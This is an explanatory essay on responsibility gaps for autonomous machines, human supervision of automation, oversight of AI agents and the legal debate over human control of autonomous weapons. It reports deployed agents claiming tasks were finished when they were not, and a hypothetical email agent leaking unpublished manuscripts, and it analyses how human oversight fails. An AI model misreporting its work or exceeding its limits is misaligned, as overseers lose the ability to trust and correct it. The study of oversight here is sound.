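Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime. He considers its designers, the commander who ordered its use and the weapon itself, and finds none of them satisfactory. Because he thinks a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to change its moral practices and laws.

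Sparrow's premise about war is too strong if "responsible" means "blameworthy". An artillery shell with an undetectable flaw may kill a farmer through no one's fault, and few people would conclude that armies must never use artillery. The premise is more plausible if it means only that someone has to answer for each death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible. That works well when a commander deploys a weapon she knows can't tell farmers from soldiers, but less well when everyone in the chain had good reason to trust the weapon.

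### Four gaps in one accident

Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four, each of which can be missing:

- culpability, or being open to blame for wrongdoing;
- moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people;
- public accountability, the duty of public officials to explain their actions in a public forum;
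- active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared values in the first place.

Suppose a town council runs a self-driving bus with an attendant on board, and the bus injures a cyclist at a junction. Depending on the details, any one of the gaps could occur without the others.

| Gap | What happened | Why the other gaps stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Software from two careful suppliers interacted in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed | The engineers can now explain the fault, the council publishes their report, and everyone had taken safety seriously |
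| Moral accountability | A vandal dazzled the camera with a laser. The bus recommended a swerve and the attendant approved it, but she can't tell the cyclist why it did so | The vandal is to blame, the council can justify its decision to run the bus, and the staff did their duty |
| Public accountability | A vandal dazzled the camera. The supplier explains the bus's reaction to the cyclist in private, but its contract forbids the council to publish the explanation | The vandal is to blame, the cyclist gets her explanation, and the staff did their duty |
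| Active responsibility | The engineers thought their job was to make the bus punctual, and never tested it near cyclists | They should have known better, so they are to blame, and both they and the council can explain what they did |

The gaps differ, so closing one may not help close another. Software that explains its decisions would help the attendant, but not engineers who think safety is someone else's job. The public gap also comes partly from contracts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

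Responsibility gaps can also arise without a machine that learns, such as when many people in a large organization each contribute a little to a harm. But having many contributors doesn't guarantee a gap. Lauwaert and Oimann describe the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. Several people were to blame, and the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved.

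### The case against responsibility gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are any responsibility gaps. If everyone involved with the bus took proper care, the cyclist's injury was an accident and blame isn't fitting. If a designer, manufacturer or regulator didn't take proper care, they are indirectly to blame, much as a drunk driver is to blame for having started to drink.

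They return to the subject in a second paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, and suggest that the gap seems real partly because people compare machines with human adults. Sparrow, for example, remarked that a human who did what the weapon did would be charged with a war crime. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that a young child is a better comparison, since nobody looks for missing blame when a toddler breaks a vase. (People may still ask who left the toddler alone with it, which is a question about indirect blame.)

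They also argue that the concept is incoherent:

1. If blame is fitting, there is reason to attribute it to someone.
2. If there is reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, someone can be blamed.

If this is right, there can't be a harm for which blame is fitting but no one can be blamed. But the argument doesn't rule out a gap in which blame only *seems* fitting. In *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), Da Silva defines a gap in roughly this way, as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility we can attribute under leading theories and the amount that fits our robust intuitions. Such mismatches surely exist, but it is unclear whether we should revise the theories or the intuitions.

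### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes people to more risk than morality allows. A drunk driver has a control gap as soon as he starts the car, whether or not he hits anyone. A careful driver who is briefly blinded by the sun may cause an equally terrible accident without having a control gap.

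A machine can have a control gap even if it is safer than a person. Suppose human drivers seriously injure someone once every 2 million kilometres and the town's self-driving bus does so once every 3 million. If the acceptable rate for a machine is once every 5 million, the bus still injures people too often. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow for this double standard because we may forgive flaws that are part of being human, but have less reason to forgive similar flaws in something we built.

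The people who design, make and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: turning the machine into a moral agent, giving its operators meaningful human control, adding safety barriers, and restricting the circumstances in which people use it. The town can't turn the bus into a moral agent, but it could hire a remote operator, limit the bus's speed or give it a separate lane.

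The main advantage of this approach is that the town can act on it before anyone gets hurt. But someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem for a similar view held by Simpson and Müller. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse through no one's fault, and that people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comparison assumes someone can set similar standards of care for AI, which is the point in dispute.

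Hidden defects also pose a problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks attribute every control gap in an artificial agent to a failure by the people behind it. But engineers might test the bus as thoroughly as anyone could ask and still miss a defect that makes it far too dangerous. If the bus has no control gap because the risk looked acceptable, the concept fails to cover a dangerous bus. If it does have one, no one is to blame for it, and we are back to something very like a responsibility gap.

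*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame, for example because nobody recorded who approved a bus's software. A control misalignment exists when control isn't where it should be, as might be the case if the bus's attendant were in charge of safety but only the supplier could adjust the brakes.

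These concepts are more useful to an engineer, because she can provide better records and better brakes. But they don't cover a case in which investigators find out everything, the right people had control, and still no one is to blame. Veluwenkamp would presumably call such a case an accident.

### What the gap still gets right

The best argument for taking the responsibility gap seriously is that people lose something when nobody can be blamed, even if blaming anyone would be unfair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less incentive to be careful, and that victims are less likely to be compensated. Victims' resentment also has no legitimate target, which may tempt them to find a scapegoat. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* similarly shifts the focus from who is responsible to how victims can make sense of what happened to them.

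This loss is easy to exaggerate. Suppose that human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, 60 of them through carelessness. Self-driving cars then replace them and kill 40 people a year, five of them through an engineer's carelessness. The share of deaths with no one to blame rises from 40% to 87.5%, but the number of such deaths falls from 40 to 35, and 60 fewer people die each year.

But comparing the totals isn't enough. If most of the 35 were cyclists, and human drivers had killed fewer cyclists than that, the cyclists could complain that they had been put at greater risk to make other people safer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize simple appeals to lives saved for overlooking such questions of individual rights and fairness. Also, if manufacturers know that nobody will blame them, they may not work very hard to get the number below 40.

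So the losses described in the defence are real, but not all of them call for blame. Insurance can compensate victims, for example, but it can't give them an explanation from someone who played a part in what happened.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do. This would ensure that someone was responsible, but it is doubtful that accepting blame in advance makes it fair. A general who has taken every precaution hasn't done anything wrong when a robot malfunctions, even if they agreed beforehand to take responsibility.

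It makes more sense to volunteer to answer for a harm than to volunteer for blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people often have to answer for harm anyway. On this view, a person is strictly answerable for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they:

- caused it or contributed to causing it;
- and had an obligation beforehand to guard against that type of harm.

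In Kiener's main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to dismiss it as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. The child's parents may demand an explanation, and he owes them one, even if he can only say that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

This differs from strict liability in law, under which people may have to pay compensation or face punishment even if they were careful. The driver still has to answer for what happened, but he can avoid blame by showing that he took care.

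The parents can demand that the driver account for the accident, but they can't demand this of a passenger in the lorry. Kiener's theory explains this difference by attributing a special kind of responsibility to the driver. Ordinary decency isn't enough to explain it, because decency would require the passenger to comfort the parents too.

In one of Kiener's AI cases, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software classifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both Carol and Dan have to answer for it. So do any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed.

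Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That is also a problem, because victims can't question everyone, and singling out a few people would be arbitrary. If someone volunteers to answer for the harm, it becomes fair for the victims to turn to that person. Critics of an earlier version of Kiener's view objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, but a volunteer who was already answerable doesn't have to.

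Kiener thinks that a fair system of answering for harm might make further practices of blame unnecessary, except when an investigation reveals that someone was at fault. This may be too optimistic about how informative the answers would be. A company could train a spokesperson to say "we did our best" after every crash, and would have little reason to say more unless it feared what an investigation would find.

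### Whether some gaps are welcome

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that a responsibility gap, if there is one, isn't necessarily a problem. John Danaher has gone further and defended such gaps in tragic choices, where every option involves a serious moral loss. For example, two patients may need the last bed in intensive care and have equally strong claims to it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, but perhaps nobody has to feel guilty if a program chooses.

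Sparing the doctor is a real benefit, but it is not clear that this requires a responsibility gap. The hospital decided to use the program, so it cannot disown the result, just as someone who tosses a coin cannot blame the coin. It is probably better to say that the hospital is responsible for choosing in a defensible way, and that nobody deserves blame for the outcome. Hospitals might also be tempted to treat merely unpopular choices as tragic. If one patient has a much stronger claim to the bed, someone should have to explain why the program gave it to the other.

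### What designers should do

The table applies these positions to the town's bus. Some of this is extrapolation, since most of the philosophers had other machines in mind.

| Position | Advice to the bus's designer |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Expect some harm that no one could foresee, and arrange for society to share the cost |
| Sparrow | Build the bus, but not an autonomous weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Teach everyone involved what their duties are, and don't sign contracts that prevent explanations |
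| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Set an acceptable level of risk, and don't launch the bus until it meets it |
| Veluwenkamp's 2025 proposal | Record who decides what, and give control to the people who need it |
| Kiener | Agree before launch who will answer to anyone the bus injures |
| Gaps can be welcome | Leave a choice to the bus only if every option is about equally bad |

A designer could follow most of this advice at once. A conflict might arise if she were so worried about having someone to blame that she stopped the bus from learning once it was in service. Its behaviour would be easier to predict and its makers easier to blame, but if learning made it safer, more cyclists would get hurt. In that case, the town should prefer fewer injuries, even if blame is harder to assign.

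Naming someone to answer for the bus is much easier than making the bus safer, so the practice is open to abuse. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) warns that people in partly automated cars often can't realistically intervene in time, and may be blamed for whatever the system can't handle. The same could happen to the bus's attendant. If the council chooses her to answer to the cyclist, it shouldn't treat her answer as an admission of fault unless she could have stopped the bus.

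## Whether human supervisors can exercise control

An attendant on a self-driving bus may have a brake pedal, the authority to use it and a clear view of the road. She may still fail to brake in time because, after three weeks without a problem, she has stopped paying attention. People who supervise machines spend most of their time watching them work properly, and engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how well people can do this.

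### Sheridan's five functions and Bainbridge's ironies

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this kind of work supervisory control. It differs from operating a machine roughly as running a kitchen differs from cooking. Baum and colleagues summarize the five functions that Sheridan gave the supervisor, illustrated here by a captain with an autopilot:

- plan, or work out the task in advance (the captain chooses a route);
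- teach, or give the machine the plan (she enters the route);
- monitor, or watch for faults (she keeps an eye on the ship's position);
- intervene, when necessary (she takes the wheel when a fishing boat crosses);
- learn, so as to do better next time (she gives that harbour a wider berth).

When people ask for a human in the loop, they usually want someone to monitor the system and intervene. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why these tasks are so hard to do well. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those same operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

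Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can bring a chemical process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but after months of only watching, they may overshoot and have to keep correcting themselves. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency, operators don't have time to do this, and the job demands more skill than usual.

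Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, he can't check those decisions as they happen, which led Bainbridge to conclude that he had been given "an impossible task".

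That is a little too strong. Bainbridge allowed that a person might still judge whether a computer's decisions were acceptable overall. Petrov couldn't redo the satellite system's checks, but he could see that an attack with five missiles made no sense. However, a supervisor can catch a mistake this way only if the computer's output looks wrong.

Supervisors get less practice as machines become more reliable, so the best automated systems may need the most investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. Only an automatic response is fast enough for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant.

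### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator.

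| Seconds before impact | The car's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that isn't moving | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts no collision | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | |
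| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Sees a bicycle directly in its path, can no longer steer around it, and holds off braking for one second without alerting the operator | |
| About 1 | | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

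The system had detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system also wasn't designed to brake hard to soften a crash it could no longer prevent.

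Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. It had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because its radar and Volvo's might interfere with each other. When British researchers later recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard version of the car, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, which would probably have been enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and its failure to guard against automation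 complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails.

The crash doesn't quite demonstrate Bainbridge's point about attention, which concerns highly motivated people whose minds wander, because the operator was watching television. The NTSB described her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions could be right, since Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and few people would choose to watch television in a car that often made frightening mistakes.

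About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, removing a coworker who might have kept her attentive. Its managers had video of the operators but rarely looked at it. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The operator in the crash had the authority and the time to stop the car, so blaming her is reasonable. But Uber had made a pedestrian's life depend on one person doing something that, in the NTSB's words, "humans are very poor at".

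### How often supervisors catch mistakes

Many governments rely on human oversight anyway. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they had little basis in evidence. Most research suggested that people couldn't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases. Green argued that the policies could therefore do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and by making vendors and policymakers less accountable for the results. The survey predates today's AI agents, but people's ability to pay attention hasn't improved since then.

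Supervisors can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. In another experiment, seeing a model's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. By contrast, a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky found that they adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The judges may sometimes have been right to depart from the tool, so this isn't necessarily a failure of oversight.

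*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents that wrote software. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible error. Sometimes they had relevant evidence and misread it. How often they found defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence hardly changed.

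This suggests that neither supervisors' confidence nor the number of tests they run is a reliable measure of oversight. The study had only 36 participants, so it can't establish how often programmers in general miss defects. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. People might be better at catching errors at work, where they know the material and mistakes have consequences, or worse, because they are busy and errors are rarer.

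### When a second look adds errors

Even a supervisor who catches most of a machine's mistakes can make the results worse. Suppose a program makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 60% of the errors, but she also overturns 5% of the correct decisions. She fixes 120 errors and adds 490, so the total rises from 200 to 570.

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 98% of them right, and a human supervisor reviews them all. She corrects 120 of its 200 errors, but she also wrongly overrules 5% of its 9,800 correct decisions. This adds 490 new errors, so the total rises from 200 to 570. When she overrules the program, she is wrong about 80% of the time. Her overall accuracy of 94.3% doesn't make her incompetent, but it is lower than the program's.

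In general, let *e* be the share of decisions the program gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With *c* at 60% and *f* at 5%, she would reduce the total number of errors only if the program were wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. Catching more errors wouldn't be enough, because even if she caught all 200, she would still add 490. The table shows some changes that would work.

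| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 120 | 490 | 570, up from 200 |
| She overturns only 1% of correct decisions | 120 | 98 | 178, down from 200 |
| The program gets 1,000 decisions wrong | 600 | 450 | 850, down from 1,000 |
| She reviews only the 1,000 cases the program is least sure of, 160 of which are wrong | 96 | 42 | 146, down from 200 |
| A second reviewer, equally good, has to agree before they overturn anything | 72 | about 25 | about 153, down from 200 |

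The second reviewer would have to look at only 610 cases, so this adds fairly little work. But the figures depend on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently, and if they trained together they may well make the same ones. Reviewing only uncertain cases has a different weakness, since it misses errors in cases where the program's confidence is high.

The original arrangement could also be worth keeping if some errors are more serious than others. Suppose the program reads medical scans, and the supervisor catches tumours it missed but also sends some healthy patients for another scan. She orders about four unnecessary scans for each missed tumour she finds, which most patients would accept.

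### When to defer to the machine

If the errors are equally serious and nobody can improve the reviewer's record, it seems she should accept whatever the program decides. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. If an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you will be right more often by adopting its verdicts than by mixing them with your own opinions.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that this argument goes too far when it tells people to replace their own reasons with a machine's output. The machine may lack information that they have, and its record may lead them to assume that it has already taken this information into account. A doctor who stops thinking about the diagnosis also loses the basis on which she could notice that the machine was wrong. Lange would have people treat the output as one strong reason among others. By default they should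 defer, but they should hold back or reconsider if:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system (it learned from adults' scans and the patient is a child);
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors (it has misread scans from the new machine all week);
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- they have evidence that it probably didn't consider (the doctor knows that a shadow on the scan is a scar from an old operation).

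These are sensible conditions, but the last is easy to abuse, because a reviewer who dislikes a verdict can nearly always think of something the program didn't account for. The hospital could guard against this by recording why she overruled the program and later checking whether she was right. If she is right 80% of the time when she cites an old operation and 10% of the time when she cites a general impression, she should keep overruling it for the first reason but not the second.

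Lange also expects this approach to preserve people's expertise, because they keep weighing the evidence themselves. That seems optimistic for a doctor who agrees with the program in nearly every case. Bainbridge's remedy would probably do more to preserve her expertise, and she could follow it by reading some scans herself before seeing the program's answer.

People can defer to a machine on particular decisions and still keep control of it. A hospital that uses a program to read scans can accept its verdicts every day, audit a random sample each month, and suspend the program if its error rate rises. The hospital needs some way to find out later what the right answers were, but it doesn't need anyone who can read a scan on the spot better than the program can.

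### Why step-by-step review fails for agents

A program that reads scans produces separate decisions that someone could check, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through a long series of actions, each of which may depend on the last. The agent in Baum and colleagues' example, which manages a research group leader's correspondence, handles dozens of items an hour.

Suppose an AI assistant answers 40 emails an hour for eight hours a day, and its user spends one minute checking each reply. Checking would take her five hours and twenty minutes a day, which would defeat much of the purpose of delegating the work. She could check faster, but then she would be approving replies without properly assessing them.

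Checking every action thoroughly still wouldn't be enough, because some harm comes from many actions together, as when the agent turned away students one reasonable refusal at a time. Baum and colleagues also imagine it forwarding an unpublished manuscript. Each time it has a decent reason, because the correspondent asked for the manuscript, works in the field and needs it for the discussion. The group leader might have approved every one of these emails if she had checked them separately, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would have allowed.

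She could instead look at the overall pattern once a month, but by the time that revealed the problem, the manuscript would be in six inboxes.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues conclude that supervisors must combine reacting to what an agent does with anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets the terms before the agent starts and revises them afterwards. In Sheridan's scheme, this moves most of the supervisor's effort from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning.

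Managers already work somewhat like this. They give a competent employee goals and limits, let her do the work and assess the results. But an employee learns a lot about what matters from her training and colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she has understood. Baum and colleagues think people can't count on this with an AI agent and so need to write down more of what they care about.

They call the resulting document a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content. For the group leader's agent, it might include entries like these:

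| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep correspondence moving, and put students before journalists when their requests clash |
| Limits on authority | Decline meetings if necessary, but never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations for cases the rules don't cover | Supervising students is a central part of the job, even when they ask at short notice |
| Escalation triggers | Ask first if it is unclear whether a document is confidential, or after declining two students in a week |

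The escalation triggers determine when the agent must stop and hand a decision back to a person. They can respond to uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs that the agent's behaviour is drifting. The group leader then doesn't have to watch a stream of email in which almost nothing goes wrong, a task Bainbridge would have predicted she couldn't do.

Triggers have the same problems as other alarms. A trigger based on the agent's uncertainty won't go off when the agent is confident and wrong. A trigger that counts refusals is better here because it doesn't depend on the agent recognizing its own mistake. If there are too many triggers, the group leader may start approving everything without checking, as the designers of the cookie browser feared users would.

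The agenda also has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to the agenda's reasons, build restrictions into its decision-making, or put barriers around the agent. For example, the group's email system could refuse to send attachments from the folder of unpublished manuscripts. Barriers are crude, but this one would work even if the agent misunderstood what "confidential" meant.

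Later, the group leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. This is a check on the agent, but it can also reveal problems with her own instructions. When she sees that the agent refused students for a week, she may realize that she had a commitment she never wrote down. She may also find cases in which her instructions conflicted and the agent had to choose. The students and others affected by the agent may object to something she would have let pass. Baum and colleagues want some inspections daily and others over longer periods, because some patterns emerge only over many weeks.

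Supervisors can inspect the agent's work only if its records are usable. A million correct, machine-readable justifications would not help if nobody could read them. Changes to the agenda also have to reach the agent quickly. If every change required retraining, the group leader might still find mistakes next week that she had already tried to correct.

Inspecting an email after it has been sent can't undo it, so anticipatory oversight works best when each mistake is small or reversible. The limits or the triggers should cover irreversible actions, such as sending out a manuscript.

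### The illusion of control

Baum and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. The agendas, inspection records and lists of revisions that the proposal produces look like human control even when no one is exercising it. An organization could produce them as a formality to satisfy a regulator, without changing what the agent does. Green had made a similar complaint about policies that merely put a human in charge of an algorithm.

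They reply that their approach can't prevent an illusion of control but makes one easier to recognize. A genuine agenda gives reasons instead of a flat list of rules, and a genuine inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The person in charge also has to answer for harm within her role, even if she has completed all the paperwork.

This is only partly reassuring. An organization could write an agenda full of good reasons and never connect it to the agent. Having to answer for harm gives the group leader a motive to inspect carefully, but it doesn't help her see what she is missing. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also inspected their agents' work, and were about equally confident whether or not they were likely to find the fault.

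A better safeguard would be to test the oversight itself. The group leader could change one line of the agenda in a trial run and see whether the agent's behaviour changed. She could also have a colleague plant a problem in a week of records and see whether she found it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends including known mistakes when training overseers. Planting mistakes is better in training than in live work, since Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a computer if people artificially make it fail more often.

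Baum and colleagues admit that their approach demands a lot of the supervisor's time and attention, and that nobody yet knows how many records people can inspect before they become less vigilant. They also doubt that current systems meet the approach's technical requirements. They cite Shapira and colleagues, who tested deployed agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as finished when it wasn't. A supervisor who inspects only the agent's own reports would miss that failure, so she also needs records that the agent didn't write.

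They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology can't support it, people should postpone using those agents instead of settling for weaker oversight. Bainbridge used the same reasoning to argue that some plants shouldn't be built. This doesn't mean the group leader has to give up her secretary. If she keeps the manuscripts out of its reach, the worst it can do is probably to annoy some journalists and neglect some students, for which she can apologize.

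## Human control as a legal requirement

The research leader can decide for herself how closely to supervise her AI secretary. When the machine is a weapon, the people it might hit have the most at stake but no say in its supervision. Many governments therefore want international law to require human control of weapons. They have been discussing this in Geneva since 2014, and much of the argument has been about a few words.

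### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The best-known phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. The group is named after a rule in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In a paper of April 2013, the group asked what sort of control would count, and called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. A soldier who fires whenever a computer signals him to would not have such control.

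The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are roughly weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention.

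"Meaningful human control" never won everyone over. According to The Cove, an Australian army website, 42 states endorsed it in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The experts worked with a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but weakened what followed from it. Their draft of November 2024 included a ban on using weapons that operate without such control, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has no such ban. It describes the control as "needed" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, and lists measures that states "should" take:

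- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a Washington Post story summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed a provision that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack, and another that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" in operation. The report also lost its references to explainability and traceability, which would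 help investigators find out why a weapon attacked the wrong target.

The phrase became "control and human judgment". Days earlier, in Human Rights Watch's statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. The new word order may be harmless. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey's reservation matters more. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate stated for the record on the last day that the phrase sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

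### What each wording would permit

Since November 2012, a US Department of Defense directive has required autonomous weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023.

This wording is looser than Article 36's in two ways. A weapon can *allow* people to exercise judgment even if they don't. And the Pentagon decides what is "appropriate", through one review before formal development and another before it fields the weapon. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, which the Pentagon had not released by late September. A Senate bill would write the same phrase into law for planning attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI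 Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what the judgment would look like. (It would also forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, which Petrov would presumably have welcomed.)

The table applies the three standards to some hypothetical cases. The phrases are vague enough that a government lawyer could dispute several of these answers.

| Use of a weapon | "Meaningful human control" | US directive | UN text of September 2026 |
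|---|---|---|---|
| An operator studies live video of each tank before deciding whether to fire | Permits it | Permits it | Permits it |
| A commander checks a valley for civilians, then sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds there in the next 20 minutes | Probably permits it | Permits it if it passes review | Permits it |
| A program picks the targets, and an operator has ten seconds to approve each one | Forbids it | Permits it if officials think ten seconds is appropriate | Probably permits it |
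| A drone hunts enemy soldiers across a province for a month, and nobody can recall it | Forbids it | Doesn't rule it out in advance, though its use must still be lawful | Probably forbids it, because nobody could anticipate the effects |

The chair of the talks asked delegates whether people can exercise control before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The drone in the valley raises the same question. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, people can exercise control this early if the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and she understands it. But her check of the valley becomes less reliable with every minute, since a school bus might drive in. Earlier control therefore depends largely on limiting how long and where the weapon can operate.

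The ten-second approval is the more pressing case, because armies already use AI to find targets. IANS mentions an earlier Washington Post report that an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces find almost 1,000 targets on the first day of their war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people may have checked the targets in parallel, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it shows why the deleted provision on reviewing targets was important.

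A weapon whose operator approves every shot may not count as autonomous. A draft of July 2024 covered weapons that need only "nominal human input after activation", and Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a way to close a loophole. The draft of December 2025 no longer contained those words. The chair explained that coverage under the final version depends on what a system is capable of doing. A weapon that could fire by itself is therefore covered even if someone usually presses a button, but a weapon that can't fire until someone presses the button presumably isn't, even if that person gives the decision little thought.

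### Three arguments for human control

One argument is that machines can't apply the laws of war. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine might be able to count the people standing near a lorry, but whether killing them would be excessive depends on how much the lorry matters to the campaign that day, which sensors can't measure.

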